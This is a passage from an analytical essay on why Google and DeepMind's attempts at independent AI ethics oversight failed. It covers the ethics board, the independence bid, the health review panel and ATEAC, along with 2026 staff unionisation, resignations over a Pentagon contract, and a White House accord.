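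A board might not have preserved the restriction either. Google's competitors were signing contracts, and the Pentagon had punished the company that refused. A board with blocking power could have forbidden Google's contract, but if Google was determined to sign, it would then have tried to change the board. It would have had to do that publicly, or at least with some notice, whereas in 2025 it only had to edit a web page.

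### What the staff asked for

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal in April, far fewer than had signed the Maven letter, and this time Google went ahead. The company had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had demonstrated against Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract for Google and Amazon to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services.

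DeepMind's staff in Britain turned to trade unions. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 people at the London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
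- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds

The third demand revived the idea of independent ethics oversight, which DeepMind's founders had dropped. Staff had reason to distrust internal channels. A DeepMind employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that management had ignored two petitions signed by hundreds of people, and that questions at staff meetings got "non-answers" written by the communications team. The employee said workers might stop improving Gemini if Google ignored the union as well.

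The right to refuse could be the most practical of the four demands, because nobody would have to choose board members or agree on a definition of harm. If 30 engineers declined to adapt a model for targeting, Google would have to find 30 others, and managers would learn early that the project was unpopular. But it would protect individual consciences better than the public, since some of Google's many engineers would accept the work.

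The unions said that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the request, a figure that excludes staff who had not joined the union. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise, and that on 20 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

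The talks failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that decides disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that Google's human resources staff had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED.

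Winning a union ballot would not by itself give the staff an ethics board. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, the legal procedure obliges an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind argues that negotiations should stay within those limits. DeepMind's argument looks strong. The union could still raise oversight, and Google could agree to discuss it, but the law would not require it to.

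The staff have leverage mainly because Google struggles to replace them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is very worried about losing researchers, and two of her interviewees hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff whom the union would represent will vote. On 1 December she reported that the vote had not yet taken place.

### Resignations and a lifetime clause

Some staff left instead. Turner resigned in June, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, followed in early October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned later that month. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*,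 that she had staged a personal "sick-out" the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday to stop working.

Their resignations exposed another limit of internal oversight. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff for life from criticising the company. Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, and said he had formally objected to it in September without result. Liguori said people feared retaliation.

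British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger that a worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest. An employee who reported that a system endangered lives could probably rely on this. Protection would be much less certain for an employee who called Google's review of military contracts superficial, because poor judgement is not necessarily illegal or dangerous.

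On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* noted that existing contracts had not changed. Google said that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels and that its policies prohibited retaliation. Steinhorn later reported that the company was considering amending existing contracts too. Google took these steps only after two public resignations, although Kirsch had first used the proper channel.

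### Hassabis becomes chair

Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind in August 2026, after the Pentagon deal and before these last resignations. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and also oversees the development of Gemini, but his title is senior vice president, not chief executive. Nolan reported that Hassabis, in his note to staff, wrote that he believed AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity.

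Several engineers feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down and that power was moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under the new structure (Nolan, 2026, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). DeepMind gave a similar reply after the independence talks ended, when it spoke of operational autonomy. Google may well be sincere, and as far as anyone has reported, it has not taken over the choice of research. But research autonomy would not let DeepMind refuse a customer, and the staff were protesting about the customers.

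The change also shows a weakness in Hassabis's case for personal trust, because an executive's influence depends partly on his job. Kavukcuoglu also takes part in management's decisions, but he did not sell DeepMind on conditions or spend years negotiating for its independence, and he holds his post at Pichai's discretion. The trust that Hassabis built with Google's management does not pass to his successor the way a contract or a board seat would have.

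Hassabis may have gained influence. As Alphabet's chief scientist he advises the whole group, and he may have more time for questions about AGI now that he is not responsible for releasing the next Gemini model. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule when he moved. But his role is advisory, and Kavukcuoglu's team will build the models.

Jeff Dean, who left for Discovery Loop the same week, told The New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean had to leave Google to get this freedom, which was close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted.

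### An outside auditor

On 29 September 2026 Google signed a White House accord on advanced AI with President Trump, as did Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The auditor would apparently be Google's first standing outside check on its AI work as a whole since ATEAC.

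ATEAC's members would have depended on Google to bring them problems. An auditor, unlike the earlier bodies, could look for problems by comparing what a company does with what it has promised to do. If Google says that senior staff must approve a model before release, the auditor can ask for the approval, its date and the test results those staff had read.

But auditors can only check a company against a standard. An auditor who examined the Pentagon contract under Google's present principles might find that the reviewers followed every step and approved it correctly. Under the 2018 principles, the auditor could have asked whether the contract allowed work on weapons. So an audit's value depends heavily on rules that Google can rewrite, as it did in 2025.

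The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies also pay the financial auditors who examine them, but the law requires those audits, a regulator can punish a negligent auditor, and investors notice if a company suddenly dismisses one. AI auditors don't have these protections yet. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

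Hassabis himself has asked for stronger oversight. In July he called for a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, according to a commentary titled *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and can fine its members or expel them from the industry. In September he also supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI. He has lost faith in company boards, but he evidently does not think that companies can oversee themselves. A government standards body would have the blocking power that DeepMind's founders once sought, and Google could not dissolve it.

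## Why the four efforts failed

Three of the four efforts produced a body, and Google or DeepMind chose the members of each. Nobody has reported that any of the three bodies stopped a decision. The fourth effort, DeepMind's bid for independence, never produced a body, so the answers for it below describe what the proposed designs would have allowed. "Unknown" means that nobody has published an answer.

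| | Ethics board | Bid for independence | Health review panel | ATEAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Google, apparently | DeepMind and Alphabet, three each; unknown for the independents | DeepMind | Google |
| Who pays? | Unknown | Alphabet, or outside donors if the founders left | DeepMind, about £50,000 a year | Members unpaid; budget unknown |
| What may they see? | What DeepMind presented | Whatever a company director may see | Anything at DeepMind Health except patient data | Whatever Google brought to them |
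| May they publish without consent? | No | Probably not, since directors owe confidentiality | Yes, with five days' notice from 2018 | Unknown |
| Can they block a decision? | Reportedly on AGI, once it exists; no other known power | Yes, by majority vote | No | No |
| Who can dissolve the body? | Unknown; the meetings stopped | Alphabet, if DeepMind became a bet; the members, if it had no shares | DeepMind and Google | Google |
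| Lifespan | Promised in January 2014; one reported meeting, in August 2015 | 2015 to April 2021, without taking effect | February 2016 to November 2018 | 26 March to 4 April 2019, with no meetings |
| Stated reason for ending | None | None in public | Unsuited to a unit with global ambitions | It "can't function as we wanted" |
| Reported reason | Unknown; two participants backed OpenAI | Cost, and AI's value to search and cloud | Disputes over information, influence and independence | Staff protest against one member |

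Participants and critics have blamed Google's ownership, the self-interest of outsiders, bad design, and quarrels or departures among the people behind each effort. All four factors played some part, but each calls for a different remedy. A fair test of each explanation is whether its remedy would have prevented a particular body from failing.

### Google's power to end each body

Once Google owned DeepMind, it could end any of these bodies without approval from a court, a regulator or an outside funder. The ethics board's contract was the one possible exception, but the board's powers would reportedly begin only with AGI. Tallinn warned in The Guardian against giving control of powerful AI to "the highest bidder". DeepMind turned down a higher bid than Google's, but its founders still had to trust Google.

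Ownership does not explain the timing, though. Google could have closed the health panel at any time from 2016, but it kept the panel for almost three years, even after the reviewers published a list of security flaws. Something must have prompted Google to act, and the rising value of AI is the obvious candidate. This explanation fits the independence talks very well. Pichai opposed the lab's release because search and cloud depended on AI, and that dependence grew as the talks dragged on. Two years after the talks ended, Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that Alphabet had combined its AI research groups to keep from falling behind. If DeepMind had been independent by then, Google would have had to compete with OpenAI without control of one of its two main labs.

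Alphabet did not object to every spin-out. In 2021, the year the talks ended, it set up Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company that Hassabis still leads, according to Axios. Drug discovery is far from search and cloud, so Alphabet could move the work into a separate company without losing anything its main business relied on. Isomorphic remained under Alphabet's control, so it is much closer to the bet that DeepMind's founders asked for in 2015 than to the company without shares that they wanted later. Still, the comparison suggests that Google cared more about what a unit did for it than about whether the unit was separate.

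AI's value is a much weaker explanation for the failure of the two advisory bodies. Streams contained no AI when Google took it over, and the reviewers who examined it could not block anything. In 2019, well after Pichai had decided that AI was central to the business, Google invited eight outsiders to advise on it. Google would hardly have done that if it were determined to keep outsiders away from its most valuable technology. It could safely invite them because the terms gave them no control.

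In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner tells a larger story of powerful people and institutions failing to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure. This explanation works best for promises that were hard to keep, such as Google's promise on weapons. Google kept that promise for years after all four efforts had ended, dropped it in 2025, and signed a Pentagon contract fourteen months later, as several of its rivals did. Google faced no comparable pressure over a kidney app in a handful of English hospitals.

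### Outsiders with interests of their own

Brin thought that outside overseers served their own interests, and Mallaby takes a similar view in defending the closure of the health panel. The best evidence for this view is the SpaceX meeting, where Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans before both went on to back OpenAI. Any company would hesitate to share confidential research with outsiders after that.

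But the insiders at the meeting had a stake in DeepMind's plans too. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) says that members with a conflict of interest must abstain from voting, and that conflicts can have an outsized effect on small boards. If the SpaceX group had followed that rule, none of the five people whose names we know could have voted on DeepMind's plans. The remedy would have been to choose people without a stake, both inside and outside the company.

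There is little sign of self-interest in the other efforts. The health reviewers worked unpaid at first and were, if anything, too lenient. The independence talks ended before any independent directors took their seats. At ATEAC, Acquisti protected his reputation by leaving, but Bryson and Floridi stayed and took a good deal of abuse for it. Kay Coles James did represent a political interest, but Google knew that when it invited her.

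Mallaby's case depends partly on how many attempts at oversight have failed. The Wire's review admires the book but finds that its sympathy for Hassabis sometimes becomes advocacy. It lists the failed attempts Mallaby documents, including the health panel, OpenAI's nonprofit board, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Hassabis's idea of an international body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. These attempts failed in different ways. The summit was a meeting of governments and companies with no authority over any lab, and the international body never existed. Neither had outside overseers who could have put their own interests first.

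The argument also applies to influence from inside, the alternative Hassabis now prefers. An executive who argues for caution is paid by the company he is trying to restrain and can lose his post for arguing too hard. Insiders can still be honest, but a rule against overseers with interests would exclude nearly everyone, so a company has to choose which interests it can tolerate and limit the damage they can do. Companies and courts routinely do this with disclosure, abstention and fixed terms. Google published no such rules for ATEAC, and nobody has reported any for the ethics board.

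### Design faults and deliberate limits

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Most of the faults critics found in the four efforts involve one of these choices. The ethics board had no published responsibilities. ATEAC had no set agenda, and Google picked its members without explaining why.

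A board's survival can depend on who its first members are, and Schuett and colleagues use ATEAC as their example. They suggest having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the members, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Such a committee might well have foreseen the objection to James, and it would have cost Google little.

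Some of these faults were plain mistakes. Google gained nothing from a council that its own employees rejected within a week, or from an ethics board whose members joined a competitor. Other faults were useful to Google, because a body without blocking power, guaranteed funding or protection against closure left it free to do as it liked. Google or DeepMind set those terms. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with strong powers, because it would be independent of them. These limits are therefore hard to separate from Google's ownership, since even a well-drafted binding charter would have needed Google's agreement.

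Even a binding charter gives a board limited power over a company. Schuett and colleagues explain that an external board can be a separate legal entity, with a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. If the company refuses, the board cannot physically stop it, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. Suppose a company agrees to pay £100m to charity if it releases a product against the board's vote. If it expects to earn £300m from the product, it can pay the penalty and keep £200m. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed what it would gain by breaking the contract. The board also needs its own money to sue, since the company is unlikely to fund a lawsuit against itself.

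According to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, Patrick Lin thought that an ethics board didn't need such powers and should merely raise issues that the designers of AI tools might not have considered. By 2019, Evan Selinger, who had written with him about DeepMind's board in 2014, wanted such boards to have robust powers. Companies are more likely to accept a board of the kind Lin described, and engineers may talk more freely to people who can't veto their work. The health panel met his standard, since it found problems with surgical gloves and excessive alerts that the app's designers had missed. But advisers can help only while the company keeps them, and Lin's standard would not have prevented Google from dropping them.

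The panel also did well on much of Schuett and colleagues' list, but worse on funding and appointments. They prefer indirect funding because a company can use direct payments to influence a board, and they think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. DeepMind controlled both the panel's funding and its appointments.

DeepMind could have put five years of the panel's funding into a trust for less than it spent on staff in a day. The original budget and the reviewers' new fees came to about £105,000 a year, or £527,000 over five years, while DeepMind's staff costs in 2017 were about £548,000 a day. With a trust, the reviewers could have gone on publishing after Google took over Streams, though Google could still have refused them access to the app. They would have been in much the same position as medConfidential, but with more money and better knowledge of the product.

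A board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, shows how a company can bypass its advisers without abolishing their board. Each of its eleven members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, or $15,000 for a year with two official meetings. The Policing Project provided staff, did research and drafted reports, and the board published its findings. In 2022, after three years, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members publicly resigned. By doing so they at least told the public what had happened, which the members of DeepMind's ethics board could not do. Axon then created a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

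More recent work tends to recommend combining outsiders with insiders. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible AI, cites the software company SAP, which has both an external AI ethics advisory board and an internal ethics committee. In the framework's own model, academics and other outside experts join engineers, risk officers and lawyers to review high-risk projects regularly. Regular reviews would have given ATEAC the steady work it lacked. But Google had already planned a combination of sorts, since Walker announced ATEAC as a complement to the company's internal reviews. When ATEAC got into trouble, Google dissolved it and kept only the internal reviews.

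Internal reviewers are not secure either. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics and governance staff in technology companies, calls their mandate and decision-making power precarious. That year, Google moved most of its responsible innovation team to another department. If a company can disperse its own reviewers so easily, using outsiders cannot have been the four efforts' only weakness.

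### Quarrels and departures

Each effort that came from DeepMind depended on a few sponsors, and most of those sponsors quarrelled or left. Page and Musk quarrelled around the time of the ethics board's first meeting. Page, the most sympathetic of Google's executives, handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai in 2019. Suleyman, who had chosen the health panel and fought for independence alongside Hassabis, left DeepMind the same year.

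The accounts of Suleyman's departure conflict. The Wire's reviewers read Mallaby's book as saying that Hassabis quietly ousted him, using a misconduct investigation as cover when a simple discussion could have been enough. They add that Suleyman's own account differs sharply from Mallaby's, and that Mallaby treats Suleyman's case as already decided. Staff did complain about how Suleyman treated them, so the investigation was not simply a pretext. But if the reviewers have read the book correctly, DeepMind's founders were no longer acting together when they most needed to.

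The dates limit how much such conflicts can explain. Drummond and Pichai reversed course on independence in November 2016, when Page still ran Alphabet and all three founders were at DeepMind. The 2018 term sheet stalled before Suleyman went on leave. He was still in his post when Google took over Streams, and he signed the announcement, so the loss of its sponsor does not explain why the panel closed. ATEAC had no comparable change of management, since Walker announced it and remained in charge of global affairs after it closed. A conflict between Google and its employees ended it.

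The departures hurt the talks, mainly because so much depended on individuals. The independence plan had no binding contract that would have stayed in force after they left.

Companies with different executives have mostly done no better than Google, which suggests that personal quarrels there were not the main cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of leading AI developers and found that most documented no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board-level risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 made firm commitments to outside reviews of whether they followed their own policies.

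These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Several may never have tried to set up an outside body, so their scores are not evidence of why one would fail. Even so, the general shortage of independent oversight suggests that Google's executives were responding to incentives that most AI companies share.

### The panel that worked and the council that never met

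The closure of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel is hard to blame on bad design. The panel was the most open and productive of the four efforts, and Google closed it anyway. In its 2018 report, the panel said it knew of only one similar arrangement, the Guardian Council at the digital identity company Yoti. Even with guaranteed funding and the power to choose its own members, the panel would have lost its subject when the Streams app moved to Google. To survive, it would have needed the right to keep reviewing the app under its new owner. Google or the hospitals could have written that right into the contracts, but the panel had no power to make them do so.

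ATEAC fits equally poorly with the view that Google closed these bodies to avoid losing control. The council had no veto and had given no advice. It might eventually have become inconvenient. According to Vox, it would have discussed how AI can help authoritarian states, and Google's staff had learned only months earlier about the censored search engine for China. But the council collapsed before it could cause Google any trouble except embarrassment over its membership.

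If a contract had prevented Google from closing the council before the end of 2019, employees would still have objected to James, and Google might have ended the year with a council that had few members left and whose advice its staff would not accept. Protection against closure would have helped the health panel, but it probably would not have saved ATEAC. Appointing someone other than James probably would have saved it, at least for a while.

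The ethics board needed a selection process that kept out people with an interest in backing a competitor, because no rule could have stopped Musk and Hoffman from doing so once they had decided to. It also needed someone independent of Google with the power to replace them and call another meeting, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody had that power.

In every case Google risked little by abandoning the effort. Two of the efforts were private, and the criticism after Google closed the health panel and ATEAC was not enough to make it replace either. Google was unwilling to share real power because AI was so valuable, and because it faced no penalty, it could drop even bodies that had no real power.

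### OpenAI's board and Meta's Oversight Board

OpenAI's nonprofit board had no parent company that could close it, but its dismissal of Altman in 2023 still did not last. The directors said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no vote, offered jobs to him and his staff. When he returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A clearer case against him might have changed the outcome.

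Meta's Oversight Board had lasted longer and had stronger formal protection when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. Meta paid several years' funding in advance into a trust, which funded a company that contracted with the board's 22 members. The board's budget was $20m a year, roughly 300 times the health panel's. It could overrule Meta on whether to leave content up, and Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. Meta still appointed the trustees. The arrangement shows that a company will accept binding decisions from outsiders on a narrow matter, but the outcome of any one case usually has very little effect on Meta. DeepMind's founders wanted outsiders to have binding power over what might become Google's most valuable product.

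### Were these bodies mainly publicity?

Some critics think this discussion takes the four efforts too seriously, because companies create such bodies mainly to look responsible. Munn argued in 2023, as summarised in *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024), that companies can ignore ethical principles without penalty because the principles do not enforce themselves, and that many companies use ethics to delay or avoid regulation while they continue to pursue profit. This is usually called ethics-washing, a term Meredith Whittaker used about ATEAC.

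The charge fits ATEAC better than the other three. Google announced the council on stage but gave its members no power and very little time. But it also planned to spend a full day with them on face recognition, which suggests it wanted more from them than their names on a list.

The ethics board and the independence talks are much harder to see as publicity, because Google and DeepMind kept both largely private. DeepMind still benefited somewhat from the board, since its senior staff cited it as one way they were trying to lead on ethics, without having to show that it had achieved anything. A body like this can begin as a sincere attempt at oversight and later serve mainly to reassure reporters.

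Julian Huppert has given the fullest reply on behalf of the health panel. He concedes that many similar arrangements are ethics-washing, and says that companies often sanitise supposedly independent reports before releasing them. He argues that his panel was different because its reviewers were free to investigate and publish as they chose. This is a strong reply, because a company that wants only praise does not usually pay outsiders to look for security flaws in its software and let them publish the results.

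Huppert also thinks such panels should not replace regulation. He supports stronger laws for technology companies, but thinks a law can set only a minimum standard and reviewers can push a company to do more. DeepMind's panel did not stop the regulator from acting. The Information Commissioner ruled against the Royal Free the day before the panel published its first report, and she reached her decision independently of it. None of the four efforts seems to have persuaded a government to hold back a law or an investigation, although such influence would be hard to detect.

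His reply is less convincing on public trust, which he accepts the panel did not win. Reporters had seen so many softened reports that they treated the panel's modest criticisms as hints of something worse. He also asks why people should have accepted the reviewers as their representatives. Suleyman had picked them, so there was no very good answer. So few people had heard of the panel that closing it caused Google little trouble. If patients had known and trusted the reviewers, the hospitals might have refused to transfer their contracts until Google agreed to keep the panel.
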